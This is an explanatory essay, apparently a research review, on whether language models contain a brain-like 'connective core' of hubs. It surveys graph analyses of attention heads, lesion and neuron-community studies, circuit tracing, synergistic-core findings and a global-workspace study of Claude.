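Each layer has two parts. Its *attention heads* move information between token positions, and all the heads in a layer work independently and in parallel. Its *feed-forward block* contains thousands of artificial neurons and works on each position separately.

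Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that these parts all read from the *residual stream* and add their results back to it, rather than passing them straight to the next layer. The residual stream is the running total of a token's original numbers and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself.

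An early attention head's output stays in the residual stream unless another part of the network cancels it, so a head many layers later can still read it. Multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives "virtual weights", which act as a direct connection between the two layers. This connection can be weak, because the stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions and a head often uses only 64 or 128, so two heads can use parts of the stream that don't overlap.

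### One model, three graphs

Suppose a transformer has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in total, and we ignore its feed-forward blocks. If we treat the residual stream as a node, each head links only to that node, so the graph is a star with the stream as its hub. Every shortest path between heads passes through the stream, so a set made up of the stream and any one head has a knotty-centrality of 1, the highest possible score.

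A researcher could instead leave out the stream and link any two heads that can communicate through it. Heads in the same layer can't, because they work in parallel. Each head has links to the 132 heads in other layers, which makes 144 × 132 / 2 = 9,504 links out of 10,296 possible pairs. Every head has the same degree and the same betweenness, so there are no hubs, and the knotty centre is the whole network.

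If the links are treated as directed, each of those links runs from an earlier layer to a later one. Any head that can reach another does so in one step, so no shortest path passes through a third head. Total betweenness is 0, so knotty-centrality is undefined.

| How the researcher draws the graph | Links | Hubs by betweenness | Highest knotty-centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream is a node | 144 | The stream | 1 |
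| Stream left out, direction ignored | 9,504 | None | 0.92, for all 144 heads |
| Stream left out, direction counts | 9,504 | None | Undefined |

All three graphs would be the same if the model had random weights, so they contain no information about what the model learned. Researchers have to measure how strongly the heads interact to find that out.

The same attention heads can be made into a graph in several ways, and a head that is a hub in one graph need not be a hub in another. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) builds one graph oriented towards composition between heads and another oriented towards preservation, and measures modularity in Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) uses synergy for the edges of one graph and redundancy for the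 edges of another.

The nodes of a graph can be positions in the input instead of parts of the model. In *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one such graph for each of the 62,480 attention heads in 151 models. The edges showed how strongly a head connects those positions regardless of content. They compared five properties of each graph, including clustering, modularity and path length, with those of seven functional networks in the human brain. Heads from language models mostly fell in the group that resembled the brain networks most closely.

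But a hub in one of these graphs is a place in a text or an image, so this method can't find a core made of the model's components. The resemblance is also hard to interpret, because across 30 vision models it had no significant correlation with image-recognition accuracy (*r* = 0.266, *p* = 0.156).

### What the layers produce by themselves

Simpler networks have a related problem. Suppose a network has three layers of ten units, and each unit is linked to every unit in the adjacent layers. It has 200 of the 435 possible links. A triangle would need a link within a layer or one that skipped a layer, and the network has neither, so its clustering coefficient is 0. A random network with the same number of links would have a coefficient of about 0.46. The layered network therefore looks far less clustered than chance, however it is trained.

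The layout gives the middle units 20 links each and the others 10, so the middle units also look like hubs. It includes no links between middle units, so their rich-club coefficient is 0.

The direction of connections also affects which heads look like hubs, because heads can send information only to later layers. In the transformer with 144 heads, a first-layer head can send information to 132 others but receive from none, while a last-layer head can receive from 132 but send to none. A head in the sixth layer can receive from 60 heads and send to 72, so it lies on 60 × 72 = 4,320 two-step routes from an earlier head to a later one. Heads in the first and last layers lie on no such routes. A measure based on both receiving and sending will therefore favour the middle layers, even in an untrained model.

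The direction of connections also limits what a graph can show about coupling. In a single pass through a standard transformer, an earlier layer can influence a later one but not the reverse. Components in different layers can influence each other only over several passes, as each token the model produces becomes part of its next input.

The usual null model from brain studies, which keeps each node's degree, doesn't solve these problems. It can create links that the architecture forbids, such as links within a layer. There are at least three better options:

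- Swapping links only between the same two layers keeps the layered layout, so a difference from the randomised networks can't be due to that layout.
- Comparing the model with an untrained copy shows whether training changed its organisation.
- Shuffling the trained weights within each layer shows whether their arrangement matters, or only how large some of them have become.

*Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) compares trained networks with random ones, using plain layered networks and four datasets, including handwritten digits and ratings of white wine. After removing every weight smaller than the average, the researchers counted how many units in each layer a signal could still reach. The number stayed constant from layer to layer in a network with random weights but fell significantly in the trained one. Strong connections had become concentrated on a subset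 of units in each layer, and these subsets were connected to one another.

This is perhaps as close as a plain layered network can come to a rich club, because well-connected units link to other well-connected units. But these units form a channel from input to output, whereas a connective core also has to send information back out to many specialists.

### Small worlds by design and by training

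Early studies often tested whether a network's layout affects its performance. In 2019 Xie and colleagues wired image-recognition networks using random graph models, including Watts and Strogatz's, and some performed about as well as networks designed by hand. In 2020 Jiaxuan You and colleagues described layered networks as "relational graphs", in which each node is a group of units that exchanges messages with other groups in every layer. Such a graph can contain triangles, and performance varied fairly smoothly with its clustering and path length. Both teams chose the wiring before training, so their results don't show what structure a network develops through learning.

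In 2021, Filan and colleagues examined network weights and found that trained networks were usually easier to divide into clusters than untrained ones, and often easier than random networks with the same distribution of weights. In 2023, Achterberg and colleagues studied recurrent networks, whose units can influence one another in loops. They gave the units positions in space and added a penalty for wiring, and the networks became modular and small-world as they learned.

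*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) takes a similar approach. Recurrent networks with several brain-like constraints had small-world ratios of about 1.5 to 2.5, compared with about 1 for networks with weaker constraints. In one version, nodes with many connections tended to connect to one another (a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5). This correlation is more relevant to a connective core than the small-world ratio, but it describes a tendency across the whole network and doesn't show that the best-connected nodes link different modules. The constraints also rewarded good communication across the network, so it is unclear how much of this structure the tasks required.

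The small-world ratio can also mislead, because very high clustering can raise it even when paths are long. *ConwayNet* (2026) studies networks in which units suppress their neighbours. Their clustering was 90 to 160 times that of a random graph, and their average path was 2.6 to 2.9 times as long. Paths that long are typical of a lattice, a regular grid without shortcuts, but the ratio was still above 30, which would suggest an extreme small world. Between 76 and 84 per cent of the edges joined units within two pixels of each other on the image plane, compared with 3 per cent of random pairs. Geometry therefore explains much of the structure, as it may in the macaque's cortex.

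Reporting clustering and path length separately avoids this mistake. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) therefore requires both a high ratio and paths about as short as a random network's. Pruning made its spatial networks small-world by this standard. Some other networks did not meet it, possibly because their units had split into separate populations.

### Hubs among correlated units

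Researchers can also build a functional network by linking units whose activity rises and falls together. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) tracked such a network while a model learned to recognise digits. The network had little organisation before training, spread widely within about ten training steps, and later shrank to a smaller, more compact group. The change appeared at correlation thresholds from 0.5 upwards, so it didn't depend on a single cutoff.

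Units that have stopped responding can distort this kind of graph. In one of the plain networks that *ConwayNet* uses for comparison, 47 per cent of the units were inactive. Their spurious correlations with one another used up the limited number of edges and left working units isolated.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) looked for hubs in language models in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*. They ran texts through each model, recorded the activity of the units in one layer at every token, and calculated the correlation between every pair of units to make a graph for each text. In two small Qwen2.5 models, they averaged these graphs over a large collection of texts and took the 50 units with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of these units were hubs in every text's graph.

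Which units are hubs could depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The units are the individual numbers in the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream's axes, and adjusting the weights to match, wouldn't change what the model does. But rotation can create or remove edges. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 3 and 1, rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces two coordinates with a correlation of 0.5.

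A lesion experiment suggests that the coordinates are not arbitrary in practice. Zheng and colleagues took five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, set 1 per cent of the units in a middle layer of each to zero, and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Units set to zero | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random 1% | Less than 1% |
| Most active 1% | At least 20% |
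| 1% with the highest degree | 45.4% in the smallest model, 69.8% in the largest |

If any set of coordinates were as good as another, removing the hubs should do no more harm than removing random units. The comparison with the most active units also makes it less likely that the hubs matter only because they are highly active.

This still falls well short of identifying a connective core. The damage was so severe that the models may have lost the ability to answer any questions. Losing a unit that helps keep the whole stream within its normal range could cause such damage, even if the unit carried no messages between specialists. The units were hubs for every text, which fits that explanation at least as well as it fits a core whose activity follows the current content.

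The graph also covers only one layer at a time, so it can't show whether the hubs connect processes in different layers. Zheng and colleagues say they have not yet looked for modularity or small-world structure. Researchers can't tell connector hubs from provincial ones until they identify modules.

### Communities in language models

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, looked for modules in three related models, Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. They linked components that mattered for similar skills, then used a standard algorithm to divide the components into communities. They used the participation coefficient to measure how each component's links were spread across communities, and found that some components had links mostly within their own community while others had links spread over several.

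In this graph, a component with a high participation coefficient is useful for skills associated with several communities, but information doesn't necessarily pass between those communities through it.

Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the communities mattered for learning by training the models further on particular skills while letting only some components change. Training the relevant community changed the weights most, but it was not clearly better for accuracy than training a random set of the same size. Training all the components worked best. The communities may still reflect real differences in what the components do, but learning those skills was not confined to them.

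Stronger evidence for functional groups comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), who studied the feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. For each prompt, they estimated how much each neuron affected the model's prediction and kept the top five in every layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict.

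This correction matters because neurons that are often on the list will often appear together by chance. Over ten million prompts, two neurons should appear together by chance about 1,000 times if each is on the list for 1 per cent of prompts, and 400,000 times if each is on it for 20 per cent.

Shilov and colleagues tested the resulting communities on new prompts by removing neurons and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the next-token probabilities stay the same. A community was *necessary* if removing it changed the prediction substantially. It was *sufficient* if removing nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers did not change the prediction substantially.

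One community has six neurons, spread over six layers, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing them gave a median divergence of 4.99. When the team kept these six and four generally active neurons, but removed all the others among the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was 0.053. Other communities help to close brackets, copy names from earlier in a text, or add numbers.

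Communities of up to 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer for 10.3 per cent of new prompts, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. Llama-3.1-8B therefore reuses some small specialist groups of neurons, but they account for only part of the computation on a minority of prompts.

The method is much less suited to finding the hubs that connect the specialists. A hub that works with every community would appear with each partner about as often as chance predicts, so the correction for popularity would remove its edges. The algorithm also puts each neuron in only one community at a time. In addition, the team excluded 17 "always on" neurons that ranked among the most important for more than 20 per cent of prompts.

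Those 17 neurons are worth examining as possible hubs, but they might be important for many prompts only because they supply a constant that most predictions need. To be part of a connective core, they would have to carry information that varies with the activity of one community and changes the activity of another.

### Circuit graphs

Causal graphs come closer to measuring this kind of influence. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's feed-forward neurons with *features*, units trained to imitate the neurons' output but easier to interpret. For a single prompt, they drew a graph whose nodes include the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge between two features is the first feature's contribution to the second, calculated by multiplying the first feature's activity by its weight on the second.

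In one example, the model is given the "N" and has to complete the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features for the first letters of those words, and then to features that promote the answer "DAG".

Ameisen and colleagues prune each graph to keep the nodes with most influence on the output, typically removing about nine tenths of the nodes while losing a fifth of the behaviour explained. The remaining paths will tend to converge on the answer, so the method favours features where many paths meet, which might look like hubs. Broadcast instead spreads information to many processes, including some that make no difference to the next word, and pruning could remove the links to those processes.

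The graphs also hold the attention pattern fixed. They show what information moved between tokens but not why the heads moved it, so they leave out much of the routing. The features only approximate the original model. In an 18-layer model, the best set gave the same next token as the original for half of the test prompts. The team corrects the remaining errors when it studies a single prompt, but the corrected version may still reach the answer in a different way. Changing the features' activity produced effects that mostly agreed with the graphs.

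Researchers already apply network measures to such graphs. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) counts incoming and outgoing edges and calculates density and PageRank, which is high for nodes that receive links from other high-scoring nodes. *ADAG* (2026) sorts the nodes of circuits in Llama 3.1 8B into 64 groups to make them easier to describe.

Grouping features can create hubs. If ten features each have one link to a different target, merging them produces a node with ten links. When a hub appears only after grouping, we should check that it also appears when the features are grouped in other reasonable ways.

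A better search for a core would combine unpruned graphs from many prompts and look for features that repeatedly lie between different communities, more often than other features in the same layers do. Some of these features should also have strong links to one another, because features that connect communities but not each other don't form a core.

### What a lesion can show

If Shanahan's prediction holds for models too, removing a core should leave familiar skills intact but make them harder to combine in new ways. If the model loses the familiar skills as well, the lesion may have removed the specialists or something they all depend on. Comparison lesions should remove the same number of components as the core lesion, from the same layers and with similar levels of activity.

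Shilov and colleagues' test of sufficiency keeps one part of a model and removes everything else. The test suits specialists, but a core should fail it. A core connects the processes that carry out the model's tasks, and without those processes the model should be unable to do much.

Lesions can also fail to reveal components that matter. Shilov and colleagues removed every combination of the six "an" neurons on 100 prompts, with nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers already silent.

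| Neurons removed from the community | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The neurons in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those two and the one in layer 12 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the community's effect when it is the only one left, but removing it alone changes almost nothing because the others compensate. The community that copies names lacks this protection, and removing a single neuron from it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

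Shanahan expects a connective core to survive the loss of some of its parts, so removing one component at a time could easily miss it. Testing larger groups quickly takes much more computation, because 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Researchers therefore need network measures to choose which groups are worth testing.

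## Do language models have a connective core?

Nobody has yet found a group of components in a language model that meets the full definition of a connective core, a small set of hubs that are richly connected to one another and central to the whole network. In two studies from 2026, researchers found structures that perform part of its function. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, including Shanahan, identified attention heads that combine information more than other heads do. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic identified a set of internal representations that many parts of a model can use.

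### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues took the method that Luppi's team had used on brain scans and applied it to language models. They gave each model 60 short prompts, such as requests to correct "He go to school every day" or write a poem about a journey through a desert, and had it generate 100 tokens in response to each. At every token, an attention head produces a vector, which is a list of numbers. The team recorded only the vector's magnitude, so each head had one value per token.

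For every pair of heads, they calculated how much information the heads' present values gave about their next values, separating synergistic information (available only from both heads together) from redundant information. They counted only information that kept the same form from one token to the next, then averaged each head's results over all its pairs.

Finally, they ranked the heads for synergy and for redundancy, and subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. In a model with 144 heads, a head ranked 140th for synergy and 20th for redundancy, counting up from the lowest, scores 120. A head with the same rank in both lists scores 0, whether it has a lot of both or little of either. The scores always add up to zero, so every model has a "most synergistic quarter", even one with random weights, and the result that matters is where those heads are.

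In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the synergistic heads were mostly in the middle layers and the redundant ones mostly in the first and last layers. The team found the same pattern in DeepSeek V2 Lite, which splits its feed-forward blocks into many "experts" and uses only some of them for each token. There they treated the experts as the nodes. They compared the middle layers to the human synergistic core, and the first and last layers to sensory and movement areas.

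Middle layers can look central just because of a transformer's layout, so the team also examined copies of the model Pythia-1B saved at different stages of training. The pattern was absent at the start and appeared gradually, which is good evidence that learning produces it, at least in that model.

The team also built two networks for each model, one with links weighted by synergy and the other by redundancy. The synergy network had higher global efficiency, meaning shorter paths between heads when stronger links are treated as shorter. The redundancy network divided more clearly into modules. Luppi's team had found the same contrast in the human brain.

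These links are statistical, like functional connectivity in a brain scan, so a short path between two heads doesn't show that one sends information to the other. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared the two networks with each other, but did not compare them with shuffled versions, test for a rich club or measure any head's betweenness. A network can also be efficient without hubs. If every pair of heads had an equally strong link, all paths would be short and no head would be more central than another.

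### Disturbing and training the core

To find out whether the synergistic heads matter, the team switched heads off one after another and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The probabilities changed more when the team started with the most synergistic heads than when it went in random order. The team also added random noise to a quarter of each model's heads and tested the model on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise went into the most synergistic quarter and least when it went into the most redundant quarter.

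Disturbing redundant heads has a small effect almost by definition, because if two heads carry the same information, a model can lose one and still have the other. The large effect of disturbing synergistic heads is more interesting, but it could be due to depth. Those heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads came from all layers. To separate the effect of synergy from that of depth, researchers need to disturb heads in the same layers that are less synergistic.

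The team then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, allowing only half of its attention heads to change. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times and training makes its better attempts more likely. With this method, training the synergistic half gave higher scores on MATH than training the redundant half or a random half. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helps a model generalise, which requires synergy, while supervised training encourages it to memorise.

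They ran each kind of training only five times per group. The advantage of the synergistic half over a random half was about 1.4 standard deviations. An ordinary *t*-test would give a *p* value of about 0.04, which would not be significant after correcting for the three comparisons between groups. The advantage over the redundant half was much clearer, at about 5 standard deviations. The two kinds of training also used different sets of problems, so the training method may not explain why only one of them showed a difference.

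Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues make a prediction about the brain that resembles Shanahan's. They expect stimulation that disrupts the synergistic core to make it harder for people to transfer a rule to a new context, without making them worse at the task on which they learned it. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model. The MATH results aren't such a test because they don't separate problems that require a familiar skill from those that require a new combination of skills.

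### What the synergy scores leave out

The length of a head's output measures how strongly the head writes, but not what it writes. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, −3) are perpendicular, yet both have length 5. A head that switched between them would change what it writes but look constant in this analysis. The team acknowledges this simplification, and also acknowledges leaving out the feed-forward blocks of every model except DeepSeek's.

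Each time step in the analysis is one generated token, so the scores measure how heads' activity is related from one token to the next. They don't measure how signals pass from earlier to later layers within a single token, which is where much of the communication between heads happens.

Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the scores also cover only pairs. Suppose a target depends on whether three tossed coins show an odd number of heads. Any two of the coins give no information about the target, but all three determine it. An analysis of pairs would miss this synergy. Calculating every combination is impractical for more than a few components, so Riedl and Rosas suggest sampling small groups or using measures that give only the overall balance between synergy and redundancy.

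As in the brain studies, the amount of synergy depends on the definition of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas report that the language-model study used a simple definition, the smaller of the amounts of information that two sources each give separately. The study's methods section gives a different definition, which takes the minimum separately for each possible outcome. Suppose one head gives 0.5 bits about a target, another gives 0.3 bits, and both together give 1 bit. Under the simple definition, redundancy is 0.3 bits and synergy is 0.5 bits. If another definition put redundancy at 0.1 bits, synergy would fall to 0.3 bits. The ranking of heads might hardly change, but this needs checking.

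Riedl and Rosas argue that AI researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. The study of attention heads doesn't quite meet this standard, because it measured the information pairs of heads carry about their own future activity, not about whether the model's answer is correct. The lesion and training experiments provide separate, indirect evidence of a link to performance. Riedl and Rosas present no new data on attention heads, and Rosas co-wrote the original study, so their paper doesn't count as a replication.

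Two features of the synergistic core fit Shanahan's hypothesis poorly. Luppi and colleagues found that the brain regions they called broadcasters had widespread *redundant* links, so a search for synergy could find the components that gather information but miss those that send it out. Riedl and Rosas also describe synergy as fragile, since losing one component can destroy information that depends on several, but Shanahan expects a connective core to keep working after losing some of its parts.

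### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from what a model can report rather than from its components. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked for representations that make the model ready to produce a particular word, immediately or later.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream in one layer affects the final layer:

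*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer ℓ, *t*).

Here *h* is the residual stream, *t* is the position where the change occurs, and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged across 1,000 texts. Combining *J* with the weights that turn the final layer into token scores gives a direction in the residual stream for every token in the vocabulary. Activity in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" at some point.

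The averaging separates a concept from its use in one context. Suppose activity in one direction raises the score for "8" by 4 in a text about spiders' legs and has no effect in 99 other texts, so its average effect on "8" is 0.04. A direction that raises the score for "spider" by 1 in all 100 texts has an average effect of 1, so the lens identifies it much more clearly.

The J-space is the set of activity patterns that a few of these directions, usually 25 or fewer, can produce when added together. The limit matters because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so adding enough directions could reproduce almost any pattern.

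To test whether the model uses these representations, Gurnee and colleagues gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-space, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected answer on 70 per cent of 50 similar prompts.

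The researchers also tested whether the rest of the residual stream carried the same concept just as effectively. Without using the lens, they found the overall pattern of activity for each unspoken concept and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the part outside changed the answer on 28 per cent of trials, and on only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the J-space from changing as a result. Most of the concept's effect on the answer therefore passed through the J-space.

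### Flexible tasks and familiar ones

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether some kinds of task depend on the J-space more than others. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The information needed to write Spanish was evidently available outside the J-space.

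In a broader test, they removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, across a range of layers. The model still did well at multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text. It did much worse at analogies, translation, and questions that require an unstated intermediate step.

This resembles Shanahan's prediction that losing the core should impair new combinations more than familiar routines. The hub lesions by Zheng's team, which ruined other models' performance on multiple-choice questions, fit that prediction less well. But the tasks don't divide neatly into new and familiar. Language models have practised translation a great deal, and picking the odd one out, which survived, seems to require some flexibility. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could define an automatic task, but then automatic tasks would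 survive its removal by definition. Researchers need to decide which tasks are familiar before removing anything, for instance from how often the training data contain them.

### A set of directions is not a set of hubs

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call it a landmark because it provides a testable, mechanistic version of their theory. They find it most interesting that the workspace emerged through training, without anyone imposing it. They also note that the same units carry both J-space contents and everything else, whereas their theory of the brain gives the workspace special neurons with long axons.

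Dehaene and Naccache consider this difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious. But it is crucial for the connective core hypothesis, because a core is a set of nodes and the J-space is a set of directions. In the example of the twelve towns, the J-space is more like a common language that traders understand in every valley than like the gate towns they travel through.

A language model may have little need for hubs. Shanahan argues that a brain needs them because it has no room to connect every process to every other. In a transformer, every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream, so two distant heads can communicate without a hub between them. Finding no connective core in language models would therefore not count against Shanahan's hypothesis about brains. The J-space shows that a network can have some functions of a workspace, but it doesn't show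 that hubs provide them.

The closest thing to hubs in the study is a small group of attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that copy J-space directions strongly and accurately from one token to later ones, and selected the top 1 per cent in the relevant layers. They then compared silencing these heads with silencing an equal number of random heads from the same layers.

| | Broadcast heads silenced | Random heads silenced |
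|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-space words that remain, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the predicted next token changes | 5% | 2% |

The broadcast heads also helped the model report its own activity. In one experiment, the team added a concept such as "lightning" to that activity and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. The model normally named the concept in up to 54 per cent of trials, but in only 9 per cent when the broadcast heads were silent.

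These heads are good candidates for part of a connective core, and the evidence is stronger than in the study of synergy because they were compared with heads from the same layers. But Gurnee and colleagues chose them for their ability to relay J-space contents, so it isn't surprising that those contents were disrupted without them. Gurnee and colleagues did not examine whether the heads influence one another more than other heads do, or whether they connect separate modules. Researchers could test both in an open model, and check whether the heads are also among the most synergistic.

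A model with public weights would also help with replication, since outsiders cannot examine Claude's weights. According to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on such a model.

### The hypothesis role by role

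Besides the core's three roles of broadcast, coupling and competition, Shanahan's theory requires limited capacity and a succession of temporary states.

| Requirement | Closest result in a language model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Swapping one concept changes the answers to several kinds of question | Shown for the J-space, on about half of trials at best |
| Coupling | The result of one computation becomes the input to another | Shown in one direction |
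| Winner-takes-all competition | An ambiguous word is resolved sharply, but two concepts can be present together | Not shown |
| Limited capacity | About six unrelated words are present at a time | Shown |
| Metastable succession | A topic persists, then disappears when the text changes | Not tested without changes in the text |
| Activity without input | None | Absent |
| A small set of central, interconnected hubs | Synergistic heads and broadcast heads | Not tested |

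The evidence for *broadcast* comes from using the same swap with different questions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They tried 192 combinations of swaps and questions, using countries, months, animals and numbers, and the expected answer became the model's first choice in 76 of them, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. The feed-forward blocks also amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, so the model's weights seem to favour broadcasting these contents.

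As evidence of *coupling*, the spider example shows one computation identifying an animal and another finding its number of legs. Shanahan describes a more mutual coupling, in which each member of a coalition continually influences the others. In a transformer, this mutual influence has to develop over several tokens. The study also didn't establish that the processes outside the J-space are separate modules, so researchers can't tell whether the J-space connects processes that otherwise couldn't interact.

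Gurnee and colleagues looked for *competition* by giving the model ambiguous input. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a blend of the numbers that represent two countries. In the early layers, activity changed smoothly as they adjusted the proportions. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, activity stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. They added this experiment after Dehaene and Naccache asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing change that workspace theory predicts.

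The sharp switch is between two readings of a single word, and repeated amplification could produce it without a shared medium, so it doesn't show that one coalition has shut out another. If each layer increased the stronger reading's lead by 30 per cent, ten layers would multiply that lead by nearly 14. When the task was to think about two different concepts at once, the model represented both, even at the same token. It did have difficulty representing a concept while also doing multi-step arithmetic, but Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss of performance as moderate. This suggests that tasks share a limited resource rather than that one coalition excludes all the others.

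The capacity of the J-space depends on how one counts. About 25 directions are typically active at once, but many represent parts of the same idea. Gurnee and colleagues therefore gave the model lists of unrelated words, and found that only about six of the words it had read were present in the J-space at any time, with one or two in any layer. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list were present after the model had read only the first few. The J-space seems to hold a small number of topics, each of which can activate many words.

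### Succession and silence

While the same lists stayed within one category, words from that category remained in the J-space long after the model had read them. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animal words disappeared from the J-space within a few words. The J-space therefore had periods of stability followed by rapid change, as in Shanahan's theory, but the text caused each change.

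A brain can move from one state to another without new input. Shanahan points out that the brain is never electrically still, even in sleep or under anaesthesia, while a conversational agent built on a language model is "completely dormant in the absence of user input". Between requests, the model has no activity that could form or break up a coalition.

Once a model starts generating text, however, its output becomes part of its input, so a sequence of states could develop without further prompting. Dehaene and Naccache note that a model told to talk to itself produces a stream of words that partly resembles mind-wandering, and that removing J-space contents disrupts this stream. This does not yet show metastability, because a stream of words can also change topic gradually or at random.

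To test this, researchers could let a model continue its own text for a long time and record how long each topic dominated the J-space. Unlike in a brain, they can turn off the randomness by always choosing the most likely next token. If topics still lasted for a while and then gave way to new ones, noise could not be the cause. That would help to distinguish metastability from multistability, which has proved very difficult in brain recordings. If the model instead settled into repeating itself, its usual changes of topic would depend on random choices or new input.

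### Networks with a designed workspace

Other researchers have built a workspace into a network on purpose. In 2021 Anirudh Goyal, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed networks in which specialist modules compete to write to a small shared memory, whose contents then go to all the modules. Gurnee and colleagues mention such shared-workspace transformers as an earlier approach. In 2025 Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen presented a network that learns to chain operations by routing information through a workspace.

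A shared memory reduces the number of connections needed between modules, for the same reason that a connective core does. Its small size limits how much it can hold, so modules must compete for space in it.

Designers build broadcast and competition into such a network, so finding either in the finished network doesn't show whether learning produces a workspace. Shanahan's 2006 robot had the same limitation. By contrast, nobody designed Claude's J-space, but the residual stream already gave every layer a shared channel. Training then determined which contents the rest of the model uses most.

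Designed networks are better suited to testing whether a workspace is *useful*. Researchers could train two networks with the same specialist modules and the same number of parameters, one with a single shared memory as its workspace and one with direct connections between modules. If the workspace helps with cognitive integration, its advantage should be greatest on tasks that combine skills the network has learned separately. To test the connective core, they would need a third network that replaces the shared memory with a set of interconnected hubs. Unlike a single memory, the hubs might let processes influence one another in both directions and might keep working after partial damage.

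### Does a workspace make a model conscious?

All these findings concern what information a model can use. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model with a J-space has felt experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the study, concludes that the study does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

Dehaene and Naccache are more willing to connect the two questions. In their view, entering a global workspace is enough to make information conscious. They argue that Claude has many of the functions their theory requires, but emphasise that it has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and no activity of its own between them. They expect some critics to argue instead that a language model with a workspace but no experience would refute their theory. Finding more workspace functions in the model wouldn't settle this, because the two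 sides disagree about whether those functions are enough for consciousness.

The model's own descriptions of experience don't settle the question either. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness, removing part of the J-space made the narration more mechanical. The same happened when Claude had to imagine what someone else felt on opening a letter from a person they had not heard from in years. The J-space therefore helps the model write about experience in general, including experiences it only imagines for someone else.
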